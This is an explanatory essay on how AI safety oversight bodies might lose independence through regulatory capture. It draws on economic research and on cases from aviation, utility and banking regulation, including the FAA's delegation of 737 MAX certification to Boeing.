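# How Quickly AI Safety Oversight Bodies Lose Independence: Evidence from Aviation, Nuclear and Financial Regulators

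## What does it mean for an oversight body to be captured, and how can it be measured?

AI safety oversight bodies test and audit advanced AI systems on behalf of people other than the companies that build them. Most date from 2023 or later. Their value depends on their willingness to report bad news, and that willingness can fade. An institute that publishes an unwelcome test result this year may soften or delay a similar one in ten years. No AI body is old enough to show how soon this is likely to happen, so the best evidence comes from older regulators in aviation, nuclear power and banking.

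Three kinds of body oversee AI developers. Government testing institutes examine the most capable models, known as frontier models. They include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and its American counterpart, CAISSI (formerly CAISI, and originally the US AI Safety Institute). Regulators with legal powers can demand documents and impose penalties. Company-paid auditors are private assessors hired by the company whose work they check.

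### Definitions

Capture is a lasting shift of an overseer's decisions toward the interests of those it oversees and away from its public mandate. A single lenient report does not amount to capture, though a series of them might.

The economist George Stigler did much to make the idea famous. His article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) described regulation as typically "acquired by the industry and … designed and operated primarily for its benefit", though it never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that an industry wants four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. He tested his theory partly on the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. If railroads had shaped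 those limits, they should have been tightest where rail hauls were short, because trucks competed most directly with trains there. Across 48 states, the limits for four-wheel trucks were indeed looser where rail hauls were longer. They were also looser where farmers owned more trucks and where roads were better, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation.

That is suggestive, but it does not show that the industry caused the policy. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a search for beneficiaries nearly always finds some. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) require much more evidence. A researcher who alleges capture should state a falsifiable model of the public interest and show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry. The researcher should also show that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough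 to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common. They judge the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case closest to meeting the standard, though even there they find proof of industry action hard to find. The board controlled entry to the airline business and, by Stigler's count, had not admitted a new trunk carrier since 1938.

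A softened report does the same damage to those who rely on it whether a company engineered the softening or the overseer's staff drifted into it. Intent matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, but a definition of capture can leave out intent if its purpose is to help readers decide when to stop trusting a test result. Such a definition would include cases that Carpenter and Moss would not call capture.

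Stigler worried mostly about regulation that keeps competitors out. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies that worry to AI, arguing that large technology companies will probably shape the rules meant to constrain them and that legislators should therefore pass fewer. Carpenter and Moss think another form, which they call corrosive capture, has become more common. In this form, companies get rules or enforcement weakened to lower their own costs. In an AI testing body, this would mean easier tests, gentler wording or late publication. Passing fewer rules seems a poor remedy for this kind of capture.

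Capture also comes in degrees. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that regulation does but leaves the public better off than with none. Under strong capture the public would do better to abolish the arrangement or replace it entirely. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, put this as simple arithmetic. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the smallest net benefit that justifies keeping it. Capture is strong when

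*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*.

With invented values of 100 for *B*, 40 for *K* and zero for *η*, the threshold between weak and strong capture is 60, so a capture loss of 20 is weak and a loss of 70 is strong. Industry influence can therefore affect most of an agency's decisions and still count as weak capture if the agency was doing a great deal of good to begin with. Moss and Carpenter suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture rare.

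An institute whose approval reassures people while it checks almost nothing may be worse than no institute, whereas one that tones down a quarter of its findings still informs the public about the rest. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become US attorney general, saw the commercial appeal of nominal oversight in 1892. In a letter, he advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He also expected the commission to lean further toward the railroads as it grew older, an idea that the political scientist Marver Bernstein later developed into a theory of ageing regulators. As Carpenter and Moss point out, the letter records one interested party's prediction, so it isn't evidence of what the commission then did.

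### What looks like capture and is not

Incompetent overseers also make lenient decisions, but they should raise false alarms as well as miss faults, whereas a captured overseer's errors tend to favor the industry it oversees. Lack of money causes shallow tests and long delays, which a larger budget should fix.

An overseer can also lose its independence through political control, meaning pressure on its findings from the government of the day, even when industry has no part in it. This pressure can make findings harsher as easily as more lenient, and it tends to change when governments do. Moss and Carpenter describe two American examples. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the mine safety agency measurably changed enforcement, beyond anything the industry did. According to Christopher Carrigan's study, the Minerals Management Service, the offshore oil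 regulator that commentators called captured after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon spill, had been under pro-industry pressure from voters and elected legislators as well as from oil companies.

Capture is hardest to distinguish from an honest policy of light regulation. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) gives an example. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. This put Citibank's card business under the law of South Dakota, where its card subsidiary was based, instead of California's. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and the bank won. The rule looks like a favour to the bank, but one can argue, as Kwak concedes, that freeing banks from fifty sets of state fee rules makes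 credit cheaper for everybody, and a regulator could believe that in good faith.

No test cleanly separates the two, but it helps to ask whether the overseer announced its policy before the cases arose, applied it equally to every company, and changed course when the evidence went against it. The conditions also reinforce one another. For example, an institute short of money has to rely on the company's engineers and data, and may end up adopting the company's conclusions.

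### How capture works

Bribery is the crudest way to capture a regulator and is probably uncommon in the United States. Job prospects can influence officials legally, because an official who hopes for a better-paid post in the industry has a reason not to antagonise it. Companies can also influence the agency as a whole by funding it directly or by supporting legislators who then put pressure on it. Threats can have the same effect, since a regulator may back down for fear of a lawsuit or a political campaign.

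Dependence on information is another route to capture. The company usually knows its own product best, and an overseer that cannot check what it hears will tend to see the product as the company does. Too much information can have the same effect as too little; Kwak cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's account of interest groups that bury agencies in complex submissions. But reliance on industry knowledge does not prove capture. Nolan McCarty's analysis, which Moss and Carpenter summarise, shows that in complex fields even a regulator committed to the public interest will reach decisions that seem to favour companies, because it needs their knowledge. A body such as AISI depends on companies for access to the models themselves, so it could be captured through this dependence without ill will on either side.

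Kwak's own contribution is the idea of cultural capture. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from someone they regard as one of their own group, as higher in status, or as part of their social circle. The supporting evidence comes mostly from experiments on people who aren't regulators. Officers in a Swiss military training programme trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons. Players whom experimenters labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were effectively random. Kwak also gives an anecdote about a regulator. In 2010, staff setting up a new consumer protection bureau visited a large bank. A bank executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, thinking he was one of the visitors, and the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

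Cultural capture is plausible but, as Kwak admits, very hard to prove, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. AI testing looks exposed to it, if only because the people who can test a frontier model have much the same skills as the people who build one.

### Four ways to measure it

Researchers have never agreed on the warning signs of capture, as Carpenter complained in an essay for ProMarket. Carpenter suggests using statutory intent as a benchmark, by measuring how far an agency's decisions depart from what the legislature told it to do. This benchmark doesn't specify what to count, and researchers have counted four kinds of things.

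Formal independence is what the law provides about an overseer's appointments, removals, budget and powers. Actual independence is how far the overseer decides without outside direction in practice. Formal independence is easier to measure because it can be scored from the text of the law. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, compared it with practice at regulatory agencies in seventeen Western European countries. They approximated actual independence from politicians using the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of agency head, and the turnover of agency heads, calculated as one divided by their average tenure. Agencies with stronger legal protection had more actual independence, though the country's rule of law and the number of political actors able to block a decision also mattered. Maggetti (2007) examined sixteen Western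 European agencies and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The two findings are compatible, because legal protection can increase independence on average without guaranteeing it at a particular agency. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, warn that formal independence does not guarantee independence from the regulated industry either.

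Turnover among agency heads can reveal political interference, but it reveals little about industry influence. Maggetti has suggested that independence from politicians and independence from industry may trade off, so that an agency that relies more on its industry is freer from politicians. If so, a high score for political independence could conceal capture by industry.

Researchers can measure the revolving door by counting the staff who join a regulator from industry and those who leave for it. Thatcher (2002), in *Regulation after delegation*, did this for senior members of competition, utility, media and financial market regulators in four countries, and considered the results alongside two signs of conflict, lawsuits against the regulators and mergers they blocked.

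| | Britain | France | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Came from the private sector, 1990–2001 | 22 of 31 (71%) | 5 of 19 (26%) | 1 of 12 (8%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Left for the private sector, 1990–2001 | 13 of 14 (93%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Legal challenges | 27, all regulators studied, 1990–2000 | 22, telecoms regulator, 1998–2002 | about 2,000, telecoms and post regulator, from 1998 | about 275, competition authority, 1990–2001 |
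| Mergers blocked, share of eligible cases, 1990–2000 | 1.6% | minister decides | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Britain looks like the captured country when judged by staffing and lawsuits, but its authorities blocked a larger share of mergers than the German or Italian ones. Thatcher warns that the merger figures may not be comparable across borders. Some of the percentages are also based on only a handful of people; Germany's 60% is three officials out of five. Some of the private-sector jobs may also have been outside the industry the official had regulated. Staff counts show that an opportunity for influence existed, but not whether anyone used it. They also don't detect influence by companies that sway a regulator through information or outlook without hiring anyone.

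The most direct way to measure capture is to have two overseers judge the same company and compare their verdicts. This happens naturally in American banking, where the law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on fixed cycles of 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends in a rating of the bank's soundness. The timetable does not depend on the bank's condition, so neither supervisor should systematically arrive at worse moments. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The gap was widest in the rating of management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also seemed to tidy their books before federal visits, so the true difference is probably larger.

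This design measures leniency, meaning less strict treatment of the same conduct, but doesn't identify its cause. Agarwal and colleagues traced the state supervisors' leniency to concern for the local economy and to a shortage of money and skilled staff, and found no support for revolving doors as a cause. In a January 2012 draft, they had written that capture by industry could account for some of the differences between states, so the explanation changed while the central result did not. The comparison also can't detect drift that both overseers share, and it requires data that outsiders rarely get, because bank ratings are confidential. Two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, which one critic quoted in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* called a bias. The equivalent for AI would be two institutes that test the same model separately and publish both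 results.

The public cares about outcomes such as accidents and bank failures, but in any single case they are poor evidence of whether an overseer is captured. A sound policy can be followed by disaster through bad luck. Kwak raises this possibility for the 2008 financial crisis but doubts that luck explains it. Years without an accident are even weaker evidence. Suppose that a strict overseer leaves a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a captured one leaves 3%. The chance of ten years without an accident is 90% under the strict overseer and still 74% under the captured one. Outcomes become informative when there are many companies to count. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, showed that states with more lenient supervisors had higher rates of bank failure. Only a few companies build frontier AI models, so outcomes are less useful for measuring capture there.

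### Three dates

Measuring how long an overseer stayed independent requires a date on which its independence ended. That date could be when its decisions first shifted, when insiders documented the shift, or when the public learned of it.

A hypothetical testing institute opens in 2030. In 2034 its managers start sending draft reports to companies for comment, and findings of "high risk" begin to come back as "moderate". In 2037 a staff scientist compares drafts with published versions and writes in an internal memo that nine of the last twelve reports were softened after the company saw them, but nothing happens. In 2042 one of the models causes a serious incident, an inquiry obtains the memo, and newspapers print it. Anyone who dates the loss of independence by the headlines will conclude that the institute was independent for twelve years rather than four.

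The same distortion affects real histories. Press reports and official inquiries give the date of the scandal in most well-known cases, but finding when an agency's decisions first shifted requires records of individual decisions, which few agencies publish. Measuring the time until the scandal therefore tends to overstate how long an agency stayed independent. An agency that has had no scandal is a censored case, meaning that its final outcome is still unknown, and its decisions may already have shifted. Inquiries can also date the shift too early, because after a disaster investigators can easily mistake an ordinary compromise from ten years before for the first sign of decline.

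## Do regulators lose independence as they grow older?

Asking how quickly regulators lose independence makes sense only if they tend to lose it over time. Marver Bernstein made the classic argument that they do in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). He compared American federal regulators such as the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which oversaw the railroads, and thought they passed through four stages of life.

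### Bernstein's life cycle

Gestation can last twenty years or more, as anger at an industry builds until a crisis or a reform movement pushes a law through. The law is usually a compromise with vague aims. In youth, the agency has energetic staff and a sense of mission, but its powers are untested, and the companies it regulates have good lawyers and are ready to sue. The reformers think they have won and turn to other causes.

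When they leave, the agency enters maturity. It has few allies left among the public or in Congress, so it avoids fights it might lose. It relies on precedent and routine and adjusts to the companies its staff deal with every day. Eventually it acts more like the industry's manager than its policeman. In old age, its routines become rigid. Congress gives it little attention or money, cases pile up, and the agency mostly protects the industry as it stands. This pattern ends only when a scandal or an emergency starts a new campaign for reform.

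Bernstein's account combines two causes of lost independence: fading public attention, which matters most early on, and habit and daily contact with the industry. Weingast (1978), in *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture*, objected that Bernstein noticed policy and political support declining together but never explained how one affected the other.

There was also little evidence. In a later article, *The Regulatory Process*, Bernstein complained of a "conspicuous shortage of empirical studies" of what regulators actually did. Moss and Carpenter quote Richard Posner making much the same complaint in 1974 and Ernesto Dal Bó making it in 2006.

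The same article describes two conditions that don't fit the life cycle well. Bernstein wrote that where rules protect health and safety, an agency's idea of the public interest tends to converge with the company's business interest, since no firm wants to build an unsafe reactor. He also wrote that where a technology is new and changing fast, the line between regulating an industry and promoting it may disappear. Both conditions can hold on an agency's first day, so a new regulator of a new technology might already be close to its industry.

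### Captured from the start?

In Stigler's theory, an industry acquires regulation for its own benefit, so the agency serves the industry from the beginning and has no independence to lose. Because both theories predict that an old agency will favour its industry, a study also has to examine the agency's early years to find out whether it lost independence as it aged.

Weingast applied this point to the evidence then available. Stigler's transport data came from the 1920s and 1930s, decades after Congress created the ICC in 1887. Two other economists, Spann and Erickson, examined the commission's first years. They found that short-haul rates fell, long-haul rates rose, and the economy as a whole lost slightly more than it gained, and they concluded that the law had served the railroads. Weingast argued instead that the farmers who had campaigned for the law may well have benefited from it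 at first, because they were among those paying the high short-haul rates.

The history of the Civil Aeronautics Board fits Stigler's view less well. William Jordan found that fares were higher on routes the board regulated than on comparable routes it did not regulate, which suggested that it protected the airlines. But as Weingast pointed out, Jordan's figures showed almost no gap in the late 1940s, and one appeared only about a decade later. Since the board's powers dated from 1938, this would put the drift somewhere between its tenth and twentieth years. However, the board had been shutting out new trunk carriers all along. When it was captured, and whether it drifted at all, therefore depend on whether one judges it by fares or by entry to the industry.

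Neither theory explains well why some agencies recover. The Federal Trade Commission spent years protecting small businesses from competition and then returned to consumer protection and antitrust work. The Federal Communications Commission began to encourage competition with the Bell telephone monopoly after 1965. To explain such reversals, Weingast proposed that legislators reward an agency for serving whichever groups vote on the issue. While a mass movement cares about the issue, legislators want the agency to deliver results for it. Once the movement fades, only the industry still offers them anything, so they push the agency toward the industry, though a new movement can reverse that shift.

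On this view, an agency's age matters only because public attention usually fades after a law passes. The mechanism also works through elected politicians, so an agency that looks captured by industry may be obeying a legislature that the industry has won over.

### A bargain that needs time

Economists have also tried to explain how daily contact could corrupt an agency. The best-known attempt, *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999), is a mathematical model of a legislature, a regulator that reports to it, and a firm, all of which expect to be around for a long time. The firm knows its own costs, and the regulator sometimes discovers them. If the regulator reports that costs are low, the legislature can lower the firm's prices. If the regulator keeps quiet instead, the firm keeps the extra profit and can share it in return, perhaps through a bribe or a later job.

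No court would enforce such a deal, so a firm that has already received the favour can refuse to pay, and a regulator who expects that will report honestly. Repeated dealings make the firm's promise believable, because a firm that cheats once loses every future favour.

A much simpler calculation than Martimort's shows how this works. Suppose that the regulator's silence is worth *H* to the firm each year and that the firm promises a reward *R* in return. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value the firm places today on a dollar it will receive next year. A firm that pays up keeps the arrangement, which is worth *H* − *R* in every later year. A firm that refuses saves *R* once and gets nothing afterwards. It therefore pays when

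*R* ≤ *δ*(*H* − *R*)/(1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *R* ≤ *δH*.

If the regulator's silence is worth 100 to the firm and *δ* is 0.9, the firm can credibly promise up to 90. If the firm doubts that the two will deal with each other for long, so that *δ* falls to 0.3, it can credibly promise only up to 30. A regulator who needs 50 to overcome scruples and the fear of exposure would accept in the first case and refuse in the second.

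This explains why a long relationship is dangerous but not why the danger should grow. One reason is that as a regulator keeps learning about a firm, it keeps finding new things to conceal. Jean Tirole sketched two more reasons in 1986. Trust builds up, which allows higher stakes, and each side can use past favours to blackmail the other.

The legislature in Martimort's model anticipates this. It can't observe the bargain, but it can make the regulator's silence worth less by leaving fewer decisions to the regulator's judgement. It might, for instance, fix prices by formula instead of letting the regulator adjust them to reported costs. That lowers *H*, and with it the largest reward the firm can credibly offer. It also makes regulation cruder, since a formula ignores things the regulator knows. The model therefore predicts that an agency will start with wide discretion and use it fairly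 well, then lose discretion and become more bureaucratic as the threat of collusion grows. The extent of this change depends on how patient the players are and what each knows.

In this model, an ageing agency becomes more rigid rather than visibly more lenient if the legislature responds in time. Anyone looking only for lenient decisions would miss this change, and even those who noticed it could easily blame the agency's staff for rigidity that the legislature imposed deliberately.

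Replacing officials may not end the exchange of leniency for jobs either. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm that operates indefinitely and officials who each serve for a single period. When the firm openly hires an official who went easy on it, later officials can see that it rewards leniency. This reputation can outlast any individual official. The arrangement works only if the firm is patient and deals with the agency often.

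### What happened to real agencies

Meier and Plumlee (1978), in *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity*, tested Bernstein's theory most directly. They tracked political support, relations with the regulated industry, and rigidity at eight regulatory agencies over the agencies' entire lives. The agencies did not necessarily lose support or become more captured or rigid as they aged.

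That is enough to reject a life cycle that every agency must go through, but it is weaker evidence against a tendency for agencies to be captured as they age. If age modestly raised the chance of capture, some of the eight agencies would decline and others wouldn't, and eight are too few to distinguish that pattern from no effect. The result on rigidity also counts against Martimort's prediction, although the study predates the model by two decades and could not have accounted for how much discretion a legislature had deliberately removed.

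Weingast looked at budgets instead, and argued that serving a large, unorganised public costs an agency more than serving an organised industry, so the budget Congress grants should indicate whom it wants the agency to serve. Weingast compared the three theories in five areas: consumer product safety, workplace safety, trade practices, food and drugs, and nuclear power. The theory of political cycles fitted best in four of them. None of the theories fitted the Food and Drug Administration.

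Weingast called these results preliminary, and the budget series were short. They covered three years for the Consumer Product Safety Commission and five for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, both new at the time. The longest, for the Federal Trade Commission, covered thirteen years. Series this short can show Congress responding to public pressure, but not what happens to an agency over its lifetime. They also record what Congress funded, which may differ from what the agency decided.

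Another problem with all such histories is that agencies created in the same wave grow old together, so anything that happens to the whole country at a particular time can look like an effect of age. Mahoney's *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* describes a plausible example. Before the 1970s, senior committee chairs in Congress could maintain long relationships with an industry, trading protection from competition for political support. Reforms in that decade weakened the chairs and multiplied the subcommittees. Detailed rules of conduct largely replaced price and entry controls, and jobs after government became a more important way for industry to share its gains with officials. An agency's relations with industry would have changed a great deal over those years for reasons unrelated to its age.

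European researchers have mostly studied independence from politicians. Maggetti's 2007 study listed an agency's stage of life among the factors that shaped its actual independence, along with the number of political actors able to block a decision and membership of European networks of regulators. Age could help because an older agency has had time to build expertise and a reputation that a minister would hesitate to attack. But an agency might become more independent of politicians as it ages while becoming less independent of industry. Hanretty and Koop measured turnover among agency heads, which would not reveal that loss.

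### What happened when officials stayed longer

Researchers have much better data on the related question of how officials behave as they spend more time in the job. In the United States, state public utility commissions regulate the prices of privately owned electricity companies. Either the company or the commission can start a rate review, a formal hearing that may raise or lower what customers pay. Researchers can therefore study many similar decisions in which one outcome plainly favours the company.

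*Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs* (Fremeth and Holburn, 2010) covers the reviews of 190 utilities in 48 states from 1980 to 2000. Commissions raised rates 947 times and lowered them 218 times. In an average year, a utility had about a 24% chance of an increase and a 5% chance of a cut. The average commissioner had served for 3.9 years.

Commissioners who had served longer were tougher on the utilities they regulated. When their average time in office was 2.8 years above the norm, the chance of a rate increase was 2.3 percentage points lower. The chance of a rate cut was 1.9 points higher, which is a large difference given that the overall chance of a cut was 5%. Commissions with more staff relative to their state's population also cut rates more often. The comparison controlled for interest rates, fuel costs, new investment, the strength of consumer groups and fixed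 differences between utilities.

Fremeth and Holburn explain this by the burden of proof. A commission that wants to lower rates must produce evidence that will hold up in court, and one that wants to refuse an increase must find the flaws in the company's case. Both get easier with practice, but they can be very hard for an outsider. A whistleblower at Duke Energy, a utility in North Carolina, alleged that the company had under-reported its regulated income by $124 million between 1998 and 2000, and the state commission hadn't noticed for almost three years.

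Commissioners' time in office did less to encourage rate cuts where large industrial customers were strongest, though it should have done most there if long-serving commissioners had simply fallen under the influence of customers. Experience seemed to matter more for getting rates cut in states dominated by one utility, where Stigler's theory would suggest that long-serving commissioners should be lenient toward the utility. Both patterns make sense if experience substitutes for other sources of information.

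Fremeth and Holburn could not observe what commissioners knew, and their data don't record which side started each review. Commissioners who stay may also differ from those who leave. If governors tend to reappoint commissioners who are tough on utilities, toughness would lead to long service rather than result from it.

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, partly avoids this last problem by using the term length set by state law, which individual commissioners don't choose. The paper also compares two theories of leniency. In one, companies buy officials, and longer terms make the bargain easier to sustain, so commissions with long terms should start fewer reviews when a utility's costs are falling and its rates ought to come down.

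In the other theory, officials are honest but dislike looking foolish. A review exposes the utility's costs in public, so the company will complain if the commission has misjudged them. If the commission wrongly does nothing, the company is happy to stay silent. Officials who doubt their own judgement therefore have a reason to leave rates alone, which Leaver calls "minimal squawk" behaviour. This should be worst when terms are short, because officials who will soon need another job have more reason to worry about their reputations. Longer terms should therefore bring more reviews when costs fall.

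Leaver compared 99 utilities in 39 states between 1982 and 1990. Reviews became less common everywhere, but the decline was largest in the five states that changed the length of their commissioners' terms. The average term in those states fell from 6.6 to 4.8 years.

| Share of utilities facing a new review | 1982 | 1990 | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that changed their terms | 63.6% | 4.6% | 59.0 |
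| States that kept long terms | 57.1% | 24.5% | 32.6 |

The difference of about 26 points is only weakly significant, as expected with five states. The full statistical analysis gave firmer results in the same direction. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average, by 12 points for utilities whose operating expenses had fallen most, and not at all for those whose expenses had risen most. An extra year was also associated with lower household prices, by 0.0666 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaver puts the saving at about $20 a year per household, but this assumes a household uses roughly 31,000 kilowatt-hours, around three times the typical American amount, so the saving is probably closer to six or seven dollars.

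These results are strong evidence against the idea that long terms let utilities buy influence over commissioners. But capture need not be deliberate, and officials who spare a company to avoid embarrassment still favor it. Utilities requested some of the reviews in Leaver's data in order to raise rates, although the fall in household prices makes it less likely that these reviews explain the result. Both studies also cover the same industry over overlapping years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them covered, say, aircraft inspectors.

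### Age and tenure

The utility commissions were already old when these studies began. Leaver dates their founding between 1804 and 1941, so even the youngest was 39 in 1980 and should have been well into what Bernstein called old age. In 1974 the economist Paul Joskow called their approach "extremely passive" because they let utilities keep the gains whenever costs fell. Yet the commissions later became more active. Fremeth and Holburn counted more rate cuts than increases in every year from 1996 to 2000. Commissions were still slower to cut utility rates when interest rates fell than utilities were to request increases when interest rates rose, but that may reflect tight budgets more than sympathy for the companies.

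Age by itself, then, probably does little, but several other things tend to change as an agency gets older. Public attention usually fades after the agency's founding, though it can return. Officials have more contact with the industry over time, which makes informal bargains possible and may lead them to see things as companies do. They also gain experience, which makes them harder to fool. The first two changes can weaken an agency while the third strengthens it, so the average effect of age could be close to zero because these changes offset each other.

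An old agency can also have inexperienced staff. If its staff leave every two years, a forty-year-old agency has a long history with its industry but few people with much experience of the job. Shortening terms to prevent cosy relationships could produce such an agency, and the utility evidence suggests it would be more lenient. However, an inspector who spends years at a single plant may gain familiarity with the company as well as experience of the job. Utility commissioners work in public hearings where opponents of the company can present evidence, which presumably helps to keep long-serving commissioners from becoming too friendly with it.

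In a new oversight body, the effects of the body's age can hardly be separated from those of its staff's length of service. Nobody at an AI testing institute founded in 2023 can have worked there for more than about three years, so the institute and its longest-serving staff age together. If its reports become sharper, the staff may simply be learning, and the improvement could hide a growing dependence on the companies. Separating these effects would require recording, alongside the findings, how long each examiner had served and how long each had dealt with a particular company.

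## How did the US aviation regulator come to rely on the manufacturers it certifies?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether airliners built in the United States are safe to fly. For most of its history, it has let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking, which is called delegation. Delegation grew steadily at Boeing until two of the company's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The inquiries that followed documented in unusual detail how a safety regulator can come to depend on a company it oversees.

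### Airlines as customers

Congress created the FAA in 1958 both to promote civil aviation and to regulate its safety. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people. Critics argued that the FAA had been too protective of the fast-growing new airline, and later that year Congress removed promotion from the agency's mandate.

That made the FAA formally more independent of the industry, but in practice it soon became less so. In 2003 the agency began a "customer service initiative", which treated airlines as customers and gave them a way to complain about an inspector to the inspector's superiors.

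Events at Southwest Airlines showed the danger. Between June 2006 and March 2007, the airline flew 46 Boeing 737s on nearly 60,000 flights without the fuselage crack inspections that the FAA required. The rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft as soon as it admitted this, but the FAA supervisor overseeing its maintenance let them keep flying for about another week. Several turned out to have cracks. Two inspectors in the same office objected, and they testified to Congress in April 2008. By then the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine, which it later settled for $7.5 million.

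The airline's contact with the FAA was a former inspector from that office. In 2011 the FAA responded with a two-year cooling-off period, during which former inspectors may work for an airline they oversaw but may not represent it before the agency. No published study appears to have measured whether the rule made inspectors stricter.

### How a manufacturer checks its own aircraft

Under the older system of delegation, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act for it. Many worked for the manufacturer, but each had a regular contact at the agency. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives the authority to the company instead. The program was fully running in 2009.

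The fullest account of ODA at Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation. Boeing appoints, pays and supervises about 1,500 "authorized representatives", who check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing managers and advisers stand between them and the FAA's specialists. The FAA wanted this buffer partly because its specialists were receiving too many questions, but it also meant that fewer concerns reached them. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

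In a survey Boeing ran in November 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The FAA still issues the final approval of a design, called a type certificate. It is supposed to keep the riskiest checks for itself, particularly those on systems that are new or critical to safety. But it often has to rely on the manufacturer to identify those systems. If a company describes a new system as a small change to an old one, the FAA is less likely to examine it closely.

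The FAA was also outnumbered. Its Boeing office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, of whom only six were senior. There was about one engineer for every 60 Boeing representatives, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, warned that these engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge the MAX because they had been too little involved in the work.

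Delegation can lead to more delegation. When an agency short of engineers hands some of its checks to manufacturers, its own engineers get less practice at them. They then find the next aircraft harder to assess, so the agency hands over more. Deadlines also encourage delegation, because a slow regulator holds up deliveries. In June 2019 an FAA employee complained in a memo that managers were delegating a safety assessment of the Boeing 787 because the agency couldn't keep up with the delivery schedule.

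Some of the pressure came through Congress. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on problems in its certification process. The agency set up a committee, co-chaired by one of its own managers and a Boeing employee from the company's ODA, and expanded ODA on the committee's recommendations. Weingast's theory would predict something like this, since by then few voters were paying attention to aircraft certification and the manufacturers were.

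The FAA delegated more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing as the project went on. It at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans (32%), according to the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (2020). By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 plans (87%).

### MCAS

Boeing designed the MAX as a new version of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. The new engines were larger and sat higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was pitched up. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

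In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, several of Boeing's representatives knew about this test between 2015 and 2018. They didn't tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of its employees worried that calling MCAS a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing system. They checked this with one of the authorized representatives, whose job was to act for the FAA, and the representative agreed.

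Another representative asked in December 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Colleagues explained the concern away, and it never reached the FAA.

On the morning of March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. It would work at lower speeds and could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA group responsible for pilot training to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual. An official in that group agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

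FAA test pilots in another office knew about the redesign because it affected their flight tests, but they didn't tell their colleagues. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the inspector general similarly found that the change had not registered with key FAA staff.

The FAA had at first kept responsibility for approving two important safety analyses covering MCAS. In December 2016 it delegated approval of the first to Boeing. In January 2017 it sent the second back for corrections and at the same time delegated its final approval to Boeing. It certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX more than 20 times before the plane crashed, and in March 2019 much the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed all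 346 people on board.

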